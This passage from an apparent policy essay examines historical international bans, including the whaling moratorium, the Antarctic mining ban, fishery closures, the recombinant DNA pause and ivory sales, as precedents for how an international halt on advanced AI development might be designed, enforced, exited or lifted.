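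The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan took no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15, then started a new research programme there and killed 335 minkes the next season. In October 2015 it announced that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. The ruling stopped Japan's Antarctic hunt for one season and led to a smaller hunt afterwards.

An AI halt would probably also need a research exemption, because safety researchers may have to study systems more capable than the halt allows. Governments that issued their own permits could call almost any training run research. The drafters could instead have a joint body issue the permits, and require permit holders to destroy the model afterwards or keep it under joint control. Japan's research programmes were harder to challenge because Japan was allowed to sell what the research produced.

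### Iceland's exit and return

Iceland had not objected in 1982, so the ban applied to it, but it hunted under research permits until 1989. After the commission refused to set a quota for it, Iceland left in 1992. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a formal statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). Several members disputed whether a country could leave and come back in this way. The International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) gives Iceland's conditions: it would allow no commercial whaling before 2006, and none after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress.

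Iceland began commercial whaling in the autumn of 2006, a few months after delegates had acknowledged the impasse. It killed seven fin whales and one minke that year. Iceland had left for ten years and rejoined with an exemption that it could no longer have obtained by staying a member. An agreement to halt AI development could prevent this by prohibiting reservations, or by letting a state rejoin only on the terms that bound it before it left.

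The table combines the commercial and research catches from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. It leaves out hunts by Indigenous communities, which the moratorium does not cover. Each year's figure includes catches from the Antarctic season that began late in that year.

| Year | Japan | Norway | Iceland | Soviet Union/Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 379 | 116 | 3,028 | 6,292 |
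| 1989 | 330 | 17 | 68 | 0 | 415 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 639 | 39 | 0 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 640 | 454 | 152 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2020 | 307 | 503 | 0 | 0 | 810 |
| 2022 | 270 | 581 | 148 | 0 | 999 |

The catch of these four countries fell by more than 90% in three years and has stayed far below the 1986 level. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by groups that campaign against whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed under the exemptions since 1986. That is fewer than whalers killed in a single year in the 1960s. The exemptions weakened the ban, but they probably also helped it last, because the countries that most wanted to hunt could do so without overturning it.

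An AI halt could not allow such exemptions. Killing a few hundred whales a year does little harm to a large stock, but one exempted country could build the dangerous system the halt was meant to prevent.

### The 2006 declaration and the 2010 compromise

The three-quarters rule gave both sides a reason to recruit new members, and both did. Opponents of whaling brought in allies before the 1982 vote. Many of the countries that joined in the 1990s and 2000s received Japanese fisheries aid and voted with Japan. Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2001 that Japan used development aid to win support.

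At the 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, Japan's side won a 33 to 32 vote to adopt a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' statement published by Scoop. The declaration had no legal effect. Changing the Schedule would have taken 49 of the 65 votes, 16 more than the whaling side had.

The members then tried to negotiate, and in 2010 the commission's leaders proposed a compromise that would create "a 10-year interim period of stability" (International Whaling Commission, 2010). Paragraph 10(e) would stay, but Japan, Norway and Iceland would give up their separate exemptions and hunt under limits set by the commission, with international observers on board. In return, the commission would approve their catches for the first time since 1986. The draft would have allowed Japan 400 minke whales a year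 in the Antarctic for five years, then 200 a year for the next five.

The talks failed at that year's meeting in Agadir, Morocco. Members disagreed about the catch limits, the trade in whale meat and the future of the ban. Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt altogether, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Judging roughly from catch records, opponents of whaling gained in the Antarctic by refusing the draft. It would have permitted a catch of 3,000 minke whales there over the ten seasons from 2010/11 to 2019/20, and Japan took 2,128. Protest ships, the court ruling and finally Japan's departure kept the number down, and nobody at the meeting could have relied on any of these. The refusal also let whaling in the North Atlantic and North Pacific continue outside the commission's control, which these figures leave out.

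In an AI halt, this kind of bargain would require governments to tolerate some work above the cap in exchange for inspecting it. Those that find any such work unacceptable would probably refuse, as many opponents of whaling did, and they might be right if even a small amount of it were dangerous.

### The vote of 2018

Japan made its last proposal, set out in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Resolution on Way Forward of the IWC* (2018), at a September 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. A new paragraph, 10(f), would require catch limits for any stock that the Scientific Committee had confirmed to be abundant enough, and a new Sustainable Whaling Committee would recommend those limits. Japan also wanted governments to amend the convention itself, so that a simple majority could change the Schedule whenever a relevant committee recommended the change by consensus.

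Japan presented the voting reform as fair to both sides. For years, opponents of whaling had failed to win the three-quarters majority needed to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, so a lower threshold could help them too. But only governments "committed to promoting sustainable whaling" could sit on the new committee. Those governments could have agreed on quotas among themselves and then needed only a simple majority in the full commission to pass them.

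Greenpeace, IFAW and WWF objected that Japan's plan would produce quotas before there was any scheme for enforcing them. They also cited a long-standing decision that a resolution cannot commit the commission to a future change in the Schedule, which contains its binding rules. Members who promise to lift a temporary ban when the science is ready therefore cannot bind the members who vote at that time. Only a condition written into the Schedule can do so. Paragraph 10(e) lacked such a condition, and Japan's paragraph 10(f) would have supplied one.

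The commission voted on 14 September 2018. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018) shows that Japan had tied the whole package to the Schedule amendment, so all of it needed a three-quarters majority. The International Whaling Commission's *Day five* records 27 votes in favour, 41 against and two abstentions.

Japan's proposal needed a three-quarters majority, or 51 of the 68 votes cast, and fell 24 short. Eighteen votes against would have been enough to block it, and there were 41. To outvote those 41 by recruiting new allies, Japan would have needed 123 votes in favour, but the commission had only 89 members.

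Japan would have lost the 2018 vote even under a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule alone does not explain its defeat. The rule probably mattered more in 2006, when the two sides were almost equal. The 41 opponents in 2018 were ten votes short of three-quarters, so the moratorium would have expired if renewing it had required that majority.

### Japan leaves

On 26 December 2018, Japan announced it would leave the International Whaling Commission. The whaling convention lets a member withdraw on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January, so the exit took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan resumed commercial whaling the next day. The government said the commission had neglected one of its two purposes, the sustainable use of whales, and that members who wanted only to protect whales would not compromise.

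The day before the vote on Japan's package, the commission adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions. The declaration reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium and called killing whales for research unnecessary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). After two defeats in two days, the Japanese government could reasonably conclude that it would not win in the foreseeable future.

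Japan moved its hunt from the Antarctic to its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. It had been allowed to whale in the Antarctic under the research permits, which only a member of the convention could issue. Hunting commercially on the high seas as a non-member would probably have led to another lawsuit, because the law of the sea requires states to work through international organizations to conserve whales. The Antarctic voyages were also expensive, and Japan's consumption of whale meat had fallen from more than 200,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s to a few thousand by 2018.

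Japan's catch fell by more than half after it left the commission, from 640 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020 and 270 in 2022. None of the later catch came from the Antarctic. In 2018 Japan took mostly minke whales (505), along with 135 sei whales. In 2022 it took mostly Bryde's whales (187), along with 58 minkes and 25 sei whales. Japan says it calculates its quotas with the procedure that the commission accepted in 1994 but never applied.

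Opponents of whaling thus got an end to Antarctic whaling, which they had failed to obtain in the 2010 talks, but they lost most of their influence over Japan's whaling in its own waters. In 2024 Japan launched a new factory ship and added fin whales, the second-largest whale species, to its commercial hunt.

A state that left an AI halt would be unlikely to do less of the forbidden activity than before it left. Japan's exit did little harm because hardly anyone wanted to buy more whale meat and most of its research whaling had only been a substitute for commercial whaling, whereas demand for more capable AI is growing.

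### The commission since Japan's exit

No group of members followed Japan out of the commission, which had 89 members in 2018 and 89 again in 2026. Most of Japan's allies stayed and continued to argue for whaling.

The moratorium became more secure within the commission after Japan left. In September 2024 members supported it by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway voted against, and Iceland abstained. The 37 votes would have been just enough for the three-quarters majority needed to adopt the ban again. The result may overstate the supporters' strength, because only 57 members had the right to vote at that meeting, and Antigua and Barbuda complained that visa problems had kept delegates from developing countries away.

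The commission last met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again. The three-quarters rule has blocked new protection for whales about as reliably as it has blocked new whaling.

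Antigua and Barbuda had submitted similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024. Its government points to its long diplomatic relationship with Japan, but a June 2026 survey found that about two-thirds of its citizens opposed commercial whaling, according to *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026), written by a campaigner on the issue. A country with no whaling industry can easily vote against its public's wishes because it has little at stake and may please a donor. Small states with no AI industry could likewise trade their votes on an AI halt.

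Iceland remains a member and keeps its reservation, but its hunt has nearly stopped, more because of a weak market than because of the moratorium. In June 2024 its government issued a whaling permit for that year alone instead of the usual five years (Statista, *Whaling no end in sight*). In December 2024 a caretaker government issued new five-year licences, but Iceland's only fin whaling company stayed in port in both 2024 and 2025. It blamed low prices in Japan for the 2025 decision.

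In August 2024 Peter Bridgewater, a former chairman of the commission, and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that the commission had largely done its work and should dissolve, leaving other bodies to take over the rest. Its members have never come close to agreeing to this at a meeting. They value its research and its work on threats such as fishing nets and ship strikes, and those that oppose whaling have little reason to give up the body whose rules forbid it. If the commission dissolved, the moratorium would lose its legal basis without a vote to lift it.

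### Did the ban outlive its purpose?

Supporters of whaling believe that the scientific reason for the moratorium no longer holds. They say members adopted it because they could not set safe catch limits, and that members have had a procedure for doing so since 1994. The US government opposes commercial whaling, but *International Whaling Commission*, a page from its fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, describes the catch limits produced by this procedure as sustainable and "appropriately precautionary".

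After the commission rejected its request for a small coastal hunt in 2014, Japan sent the members who had voted against it a questionnaire about their scientific and legal reasons. Most of those who replied just restated their support for the moratorium, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan was not a neutral judge of the answers, but its account fits the voting record. If scientific doubt had been the main reason for supporting the ban, the completion of the procedure should have won over some of the ban's supporters, and there is little sign that it did.

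The other explanation is that the members' aims changed. The European Union told Japan in 2018 that the convention's focus had shifted over time. Greenpeace, IFAW and WWF accused Japan of trying to return the commission to its past focus on exploitation. Many people now think it wrong to kill whales, however many there are, and a democratic government may reasonably act on that belief. Treaties may also develop, and paragraph 10(e) did not oblige any member to vote for whaling once the stocks had recovered.

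The evidence favours the second explanation, although "changed" is imprecise, because some members had wanted to end whaling for good since before 1982 and later recruits strengthened both camps. Other international bodies have reopened fisheries after the fish recovered, so scientific caution doesn't usually keep a ban in place for forty years. The lack of an inspection scheme was a more serious scientific and practical reason for delay, but the ban's supporters stopped negotiating one in 2007 and kept the ban.

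An AI halt might be easier to lift than the whaling moratorium because more countries would lose something by keeping it. Most of the commission's members have no whaling industry, so the ban takes nothing from them. An AI halt would deprive almost every country of benefits such as better medicine and faster economic growth, so many more governments would press to lift it than the three that oppose the whaling ban. That pressure could also end the halt too early. Countries that were behind in AI, or whose citizens had come to regard superintelligence as wrong in itself, might still form a minority large enough to keep the halt in place.

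## The Antarctic mining ban

Unlike the ban on commercial whaling, the ban on mining in Antarctica has a written condition for ending it. It also has an unusual rule about when a state may leave. Neither provision can be used before 2048.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and freezes seven countries' territorial claims there. It has 58 parties. Of these, 29 are consultative parties, which do substantial research in Antarctica and make the decisions, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The treaty's negotiators left mining out because they thought it was too early to address it.

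### The mining convention of 1988

The question of Antarctic mining came up in 1970, after companies asked about prospecting in the surrounding seas. According to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of a US State Department handbook, the consultative parties in 1977 urged their own citizens and other states not to explore for minerals or extract them while talks on a set of rules were making progress. Like Eisenhower's pause in nuclear testing, this moratorium was voluntary and depended on continuing negotiations. A group of scientists advised that the environmental risks were great, but not great enough to rule out mining from the start.

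Formal negotiations ran from 1982 to 1988 and produced the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. It divided mining into three stages. Prospecting meant surveys and small samples, with drilling normally no deeper than 25 metres. Exploration meant drilling to measure a particular deposit, and development meant extracting the minerals. Nobody could explore or develop a deposit without an approved plan. The members would first have to judge that the work would not significantly harm the air, water, wildlife or climate, that safe technology existed, and that somebody could monitor the effects and respond to an accident. Operators would be liable for environmental damage even if they had not been careless.

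The convention could take effect only if all seven states with territorial claims joined. In 1989 Australia and France, both claimants, refused to ratify it and called for a complete ban on mining. Public opposition had been growing, and that March the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Nineteen states signed the convention but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's page *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

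After two refusals ended the six-year project, the consultative parties worked out a ban in four sessions during 1990 and 1991. They adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991 as part of a broader agreement on the Antarctic environment, usually known as the Madrid Protocol. All 26 states that were consultative parties at the time had to ratify the Protocol before it could take effect, which it did on 14 January 1998. A similar requirement has kept the nuclear test-ban treaty out of force for thirty years. All 26 states probably ratified the Protocol because they gave up very little by agreeing not to mine.

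### What it takes to lift the ban

Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The Protocol does not allow reservations, so no state can join it and exempt itself from the ban, as Iceland did with the whaling moratorium. A state also cannot become a consultative party without joining the Protocol, so newcomers cannot gain a vote while staying free to mine.

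Under Article 25, an amendment to the ban before January 2048 needs the agreement of all 29 consultative parties and takes effect only when all of them have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block a change, and they include both Russia and Ukraine.

From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any consultative party can demand a conference to review it. The conference can adopt an amendment if a majority of the Protocol's parties agree, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. This means at least 20 of those states must agree, so seven can block an amendment.

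Once adopted, the amendment takes effect only if three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of today's 29 parties is 22, so getting all 26 to ratify is the harder requirement. Any of the 26 can block the amendment by not ratifying it. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic became consultative parties later, so none of them can block it alone.

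An amendment to the mining ban must also include rules to replace it. Under Article 25 of the Protocol, the ban continues until binding rules on mining are in force, including an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The abandoned 1988 convention was meant to provide such rules. Countries therefore don't have to prove that mining is safe before the ban can be relaxed, but they must have a system for judging whether it is.

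The Antarctic mining ban can be lifted only by an amendment that also sets new rules for mining. This avoids one of the problems that defeated the whaling negotiators, who could not agree whether new inspections should also end the whaling ban. The parties to an AI halt could likewise agree that it would end only when a licensing system for advanced AI took effect, and vote on both together. The halt's firmest supporters could still reject every licensing system, much as opponents of whaling rejected inspections.

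The mining ban has no end date, though many people believe that it expires in 2048. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* describes this belief as a misinterpretation. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol*, from a coalition of environmental groups, describes the ban as indefinite, with a review that parties may request in 2048. If no party requests one, the ban continues. The Antarctic Treaty itself has allowed a similar review since 1991, and no state has ever asked for one.

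### A right to leave that depends on other states

In 1991 the United States sought an exit clause because it was unwilling to let a single state preserve the mining ban forever by refusing to ratify an amendment. Under the resulting clause, if a review conference adopts an amendment to the ban and it has not taken effect three years later, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. That party's obligations end two years after it gives notice.

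| Step | Requirement | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| A party requests a review conference | Fifty years since the Protocol took effect | January 2048 |
| The conference adopts an amendment with mining rules | A majority of parties, including 20 of the 26 | January 2048 |
| A party gives notice of withdrawal | Three years since adoption, with the amendment still not in force | January 2051 |
| The withdrawal takes effect | Two years since notice | January 2053 |

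An exit in January 2053 would require the conference to meet and agree on mining rules within days. If agreement took six years, as it did for the 1988 convention, the earliest exit would be in 2059, although governments could start drafting before 2048.

This clause is much narrower than the extraordinary-events clause in arms control treaties, because a state cannot leave on its own judgement. It must first persuade 19 others in the group of 26 to support a set of mining rules, so any seven of them can block this route. The Protocol has no other exit clause, and under default treaty law a state probably could not withdraw sooner unless all the others consented.

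The withdrawal clause would matter most if a few states held out. Suppose 25 of the 26 ratify the new mining rules and one refuses. After three years, any of the 25 can give notice, and two years later it can leave both the ban and the Protocol's other environmental rules. The state that refused then has to choose between mining under agreed rules and mining with hardly any, which gives it a reason to ratify. The clause weakens the veto that each of the 26 holds over ratification, but any seven of them can still stop an amendment at the conference. Seven of 26 is close to the share of votes needed to block a change to the whaling ban.

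An AI halt could use the same sequence with much shorter periods. No single state could lawfully withdraw on its own or keep the halt in place forever. But a member that believed a rival was secretly breaking the halt would have no exit clause to use, and if it could not prove a material breach, it might start a secret project of its own.

### The dispute over Russia's surveys

PMGE, a subsidiary of Russia's state mineral explorer Rosgeo, has searched for signs of oil and gas in the Southern Ocean almost every year since the mining ban took effect in 1998. PMGE's ship, the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, maps the rock beneath the seabed using seismic waves and measurements of gravity and magnetism. *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026), an investigation by the South African news site Daily Maverick, found that PMGE's expedition diaries since 2018 contain nearly twenty references to the oil,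 gas or mineral potential of the one sector of Antarctica that no country claims.

Russia says the surveys are scientific research, which Article 7 permits. *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* explains that geologists sometimes use virtually the same methods for research and prospecting, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Research differs in that states must announce it in advance and make the results freely available. The 1988 convention, which never became law, defined prospecting by its aim of identifying areas with mineral potential for possible exploration and development. The aims in PMGE's diaries come close to that definition.

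Russia has also been less open than a research programme should be. Protesters met the Karpinsky in Cape Town in January 2023, according to Reuters' *Russian Antarctic vessel docks in South Africa as green groups protest*, and PMGE's website stopped reporting the ship's movements after that season. At the consultative parties' meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, Russia reported that the ship had surveyed two areas of Antarctic seabed in the 2024–25 season. But the ship's tracking signal had placed it in the Baltic Sea or Russian waters throughout that season, and the Estonian navy told Daily Maverick that, according to its surveillance data, the Karpinsky had not left Russian waters since May 2024. The ship was most likely broadcasting a false position, as an Estonian official confirmed it had done in September 2024.

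Other governments have reacted cautiously. In May 2024 a senior British official defended the surveys as science at a parliamentary hearing. A committee of the British parliament later called for decisive action against attempts to erode the Protocol, according to Daily Maverick (2025). The UK government's *UK Antarctic Strategy to 2035* (2025), published that December, includes a chapter on countering mining. In a statement to Parliament about the strategy, a minister promised to uphold the ban on "commercial mineral resource activity". Article 7 is broader, since it also covers a state company that looks for minerals without selling any.

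In February 2026 Jim Risch, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accused Russia of violating the treaty (Walters, *US Senate chair*). South Africa has mostly accepted that the surveys are science, although its environment minister at the time asked in May 2025 why anyone would look for oil and gas they were not allowed to extract. Russia reaffirmed the mining ban in 2023.

Yet no state submitted a paper about the surveys to the Hiroshima meeting. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that the parties welcomed an American inspection that January of Antarctic stations, including a Russian one. Station inspections reveal little about a ship at sea, and inspectors may check ships only while they load or unload in Antarctica. The consultative parties must also agree unanimously to act, so Russia could block a decision against itself. China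 and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins this way in Hiroshima, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026).

If two parties disagree about Article 7 and fail to settle within twelve months, either can take the dispute to arbitration without the other's consent, so Russia could not block a case. No government has brought one over Russia's surveys. Some may fear that a tribunal would accept Russia's defence and make the research exemption even wider, or that Russia would ignore a ruling against it.

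The parties to an AI halt would face a harder version of this dispute if they exempted research. In Antarctica, a state can show that its work is science by publishing its data, and doing so is harmless. Publishing research on how to build more capable AI could help other developers reach the level of capability that the halt forbids. A joint inspectorate might have to review the results in confidence instead, and its members would need to trust one another not to use them.

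### Would the ban survive pressure to mine?

No state has drilled for oil in Antarctica or asked to end the ban. This may be only because mining there would be unprofitable. Ice up to several kilometres thick covers about 98% of the land, and offshore drilling would have to contend with sea ice, icebergs and long voyages to port. Geologists have found coal and iron ore, but nobody could extract them at a profit today. A mining company would also need secure legal rights to a deposit, which are hard to get because states disagree about who owns the land.

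Rosgeo's estimates seem to suggest otherwise. In 2020 the company put the potential oil and gas off East Antarctica at 70 billion tonnes, or about 500 billion barrels, equal to around thirteen years of world oil consumption. But Rosgeo has an interest in finding deposits, and it based this figure on surveys rather than wells. The figure doesn't indicate how much oil anyone could recover, or at what price.

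Defenders of the ban as a precedent can reply that governments banned mining when they expected it to happen. Companies had been interested since 1970, and governments had just spent six years writing rules for mining. The United States also bargained for a way out of the ban, which it had little reason to do if it was sure that mining would never be profitable.

This reply is only partly convincing. *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* describes a concern with how to regulate mining "were it ever to occur", and the preamble to the 1988 convention mentions only a possibility that exploitable minerals exist. The consultative parties often made rules early. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, their convention on seals pre-empted a revival of commercial sealing that never came. They probably regarded mining as a real prospect for some later decade, and the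 right to leave let the United States keep that option while giving up little.

The mining ban is therefore good evidence that states will give up a distant benefit before anyone depends on it, but weak evidence about whether they would keep the ban if the benefit became large and immediate. The closest test so far is the Russian surveys, which suggest that one major party is willing to pay for information about resources it may not lawfully extract for decades, while still publicly supporting the ban. A stronger test would come if drilling in polar seas became much cheaper, or if a government asked for a review conference in 2048 with a mining plan ready.

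Governments banned Antarctic mining before any Antarctic mining industry existed to oppose them. A cap on the largest AI training runs would restrict companies that already exist and products that people already use. The Antarctic example is more relevant to methods of AI development that nobody relies on yet. Governments could probably ban those more easily, provided they acted before the methods became profitable.

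## Bans that were lifted by agreement or reached an end date

Famous cases make planned endings look rarer than they are. The whaling ban is well known because it has never ended, and the ABM and INF treaties because the United States withdrew from them. When governments lift a ban as planned, hardly anyone outside the industry notices.

Six other restraints came with a plan for how they could be eased or ended. Fishing countries reopened the Flemish Cap cod fishery, scientists ended a pause on some genetic experiments, and governments twice allowed sales under the ivory ban. The ban on pollock fishing in the central Bering Sea depends on the size of the fish stock. The agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean has a fixed term that can be extended. The Washington Naval Treaty ended on the earliest date it allowed.

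### The Flemish Cap cod closure

The Flemish Cap is an undersea bank in international waters east of Newfoundland. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing there, closed the bank's cod fishery in 1999 after the stock collapsed. The closure had no end date. NAFO's members set catch limits at their annual meetings, after hearing from a Scientific Council that estimates the stocks. At that time, a simple majority could reopen a fishery.

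In June 2009 the Scientific Council found enough evidence of recovery to allow a little fishing. It advised members to catch no larger a share of the stock than in 2008, which meant a catch of about 4,125 tonnes. NAFO's *Report of the Fisheries Commission and its Subsidiary Body (STACTIC)* (2009) records that in September the members voted to reopen the fishery in 2010 with a limit of 5,500 tonnes, a third more than advised. Norway and the United States voted against the limit because it exceeded the advice, and Iceland abstained. A Canadian official defended the limit in Parliament and called the advised 4,125 tonnes "very conservative", according to openparliament.ca.

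The members also had to divide the catch, and they reused each country's share from 1998, the last year before the closure. Ukraine accepted this for 2010 but asked for a new division later, and several others agreed that the old shares should not automatically apply. A similar dispute could delay the lifting of an AI halt if the parties had to decide who could start large training runs first. A default order written into the agreement would at least let them begin.

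Better enforcement probably made reopening easier. Serious violations in NAFO's waters fell from 13 in 2005 to none in 2008, according to Canadian parliamentary records on openparliament.ca. The members also kept the closure's strict limit on bycatch, the cod that boats catch while fishing for other species.

The cod continued to recover at first, although NAFO (2011) reported that the redfish and shrimp they eat were declining. *Spanish Cod Quota Increases by 50 Per cent* (Towers) reported that the catch limit rose to 9,280 tonnes in 2012 and about 14,100 in 2013. The limit later fell, and for 2021 NAFO's members cut it to 1,500 tonnes and closed the fishery for the first three months of the year (FiskerForum).

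NAFO could lift one ban and keep another, depending on the state of the fish. At the same 2009 meeting, it reopened a redfish fishery at exactly the level the scientists advised, but it later extended its ban on fishing for cod on the southern Grand Banks by at least three years. According to World Fishing, that cod stock was growing but was still only about 10% of its historical size.

NAFO took a tolerable risk when it set its limit a third above its scientists' advice, because it could lower the limit the next year. The parties to an AI halt might not be able to correct the mistake if they raised the cap too far.

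### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It was voluntary, and no government had adopted it.

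About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that scientists should still not do the most dangerous experiments. The pause had lasted seven months. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules for the laboratories it paid for.

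Starting in 1979, NIH substantially loosened the strict rules that had replaced the pause, as experiments suggested that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt.

The condition for ending the pause was vague, and nobody measured whether the hazards had been "better evaluated". The scientists at Asilomar could settle the matter in a few days largely because they were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. Critics have objected to this ever since, pointing out that the organizers invited few outsiders and kept biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda.

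In 1977, soon after the new rules took effect, a San Francisco laboratory racing competitors to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. A more serious problem was that Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. The pause and the rules restrained scientists who published their results and depended on public grants, but did not restrain a military programme.

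AI developers could likewise replace a halt with safety rules that vary with the risk. They would need something as useful as the weakened bacteria, which gave biologists a physical barrier they could test in advance.

### Ivory sales under the 1989 trade ban

In 1989 the members of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, voted to ban the international ivory trade, and the ban took effect in January 1990. The members can loosen it by a two-thirds majority. Several southern African countries with large elephant populations wanted to sell their growing stockpiles of ivory, much of it from animals that had died naturally.

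In 1997 CITES members allowed Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to make one sale of ivory to Japan, provided that a CITES committee first approved the controls in all four countries. The sale took place in 1999 and involved about 50 tonnes. The members conditionally approved another in 2002, but it did not happen until 2008, partly because they first wanted baseline data on poaching. Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe then sold about 102 tonnes to traders from China and Japan for roughly $15 million. The four countries had to spend the money on elephant conservation and local communities. As part of the deal, members could not propose further sales from them for nine years. Members have not approved any since.

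Poaching rose across Africa after the 2008 sale and peaked around 2011. Whether the sale contributed is disputed. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar, in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (2016), used counts of dead elephants to estimate poaching. They found that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66% when the sale was announced, and suggested that legal ivory had made poached ivory easier to sell and more acceptable to buy.

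The statisticians Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn objected that this analysis gave places with a handful of carcasses as much weight as places with hundreds. When they analysed the data differently, they found no sudden jump. Hsiang and Sekar replied that their result held up under other methods. A gradual rise could be explained by the growing number of Chinese consumers who could afford ivory, but a sudden jump in 2008 would be hard to explain that way. The data probably cannot settle the question, because there was only one large sale after monitoring began and there is no comparable case without it.

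Partially lifting an AI halt would carry the risk that Hsiang and Sekar describe. If some developers were allowed large training runs, others could disguise forbidden runs as permitted ones, so inspectors would need a way to trace each run to its permit. The parties would also need good measurements from before the change to judge its effects. CITES had several years of poaching data from before the 2008 sale, yet researchers still disagree about the sale's effect.

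### The pollock ban and its numerical condition

The fishing zones of Russia and the United States enclose a patch of international water in the central Bering Sea. Fleets from several countries began catching large amounts of pollock there in the 1980s. The catch peaked at 1.45 million tonnes in 1989, according to NOAA's *Annual Conference on Convention on Pollock Resources*, and fell to 10,000 tonnes by 1992. That year China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to suspend fishing there, and in 1994 they signed a treaty that set a condition for resuming it.

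Under the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), the parties try to agree on a catch limit every year. If they cannot, a formula sets it. Fishing remains banned while the stock is below 1.67 million tonnes, and the permitted catch rises in steps above that. One Russian and one American institution are supposed to estimate the stock together. If the institutions lack the data, American scientists estimate the pollock near Bogoslof Island, in the Aleutians, and the parties assume that this is 60% of the total.

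The Bogoslof stock would therefore have to reach about 1 million tonnes. The latest survey, in 2020, found about 345,000 tonnes, which implies a total stock of 575,000 tonnes, about a third of the threshold for the total. The report of the convention's Annual Conference of the Parties (2024) also gives a slightly higher figure for the same survey, which would raise the total to only about 613,000 tonnes. The parties set the 2024 catch at zero, as the formula required.

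Fishing has not resumed because the stock has not recovered, and it's unclear why. Pollock are plentiful nearby, and American boats caught about 1.26 million tonnes in the eastern Bering Sea in 2023. Many of the fish caught in the 1980s may have spilled over from neighbouring stocks during unusually good years. If so, the stock may have been as large as the threshold only temporarily, and will rarely be that large again.

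Measuring the stock has become a problem too. The United States suspended the Bogoslof survey in 2023 for lack of money and said it was considering a survey every four years instead of every two. It argued that the stock was unlikely to change much in the near future. Japan, which still hopes to fish there, called the suspension regrettable. The United States has a large pollock fishery in its own waters, so it has little commercial reason to pay for the survey. If lifting an AI halt depended on a safety test, the parties should agree in advance who would pay for the test and how often to run it.

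Meeting the threshold might not be enough to reopen the fishery. The formula prevents any one country from blocking a catch limit, but the parties must divide the catch by consensus. If that fails, they may fish without national quotas, but only under a management system they must also adopt by consensus. A country that opposed reopening could therefore still obstruct it, though nobody has tested this part of the treaty.

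### The central Arctic Ocean agreement

Nine countries and the European Union signed the *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (Canada Treaty Series, 2018) before anyone had fished there commercially. Melting ice was opening the area, and scientists knew little about its fish. The parties may not allow commercial fishing there until a regional fisheries organization or the parties themselves adopt rules for managing it.

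The agreement has an initial term of 16 years, which began when it entered into force on 25 June 2021 and ends in June 2037. After that, it is extended for five years at a time unless a party objects. One objection prevents the extension and ends the agreement for everyone. A party can also withdraw on six months' notice, but the agreement then continues for the others.

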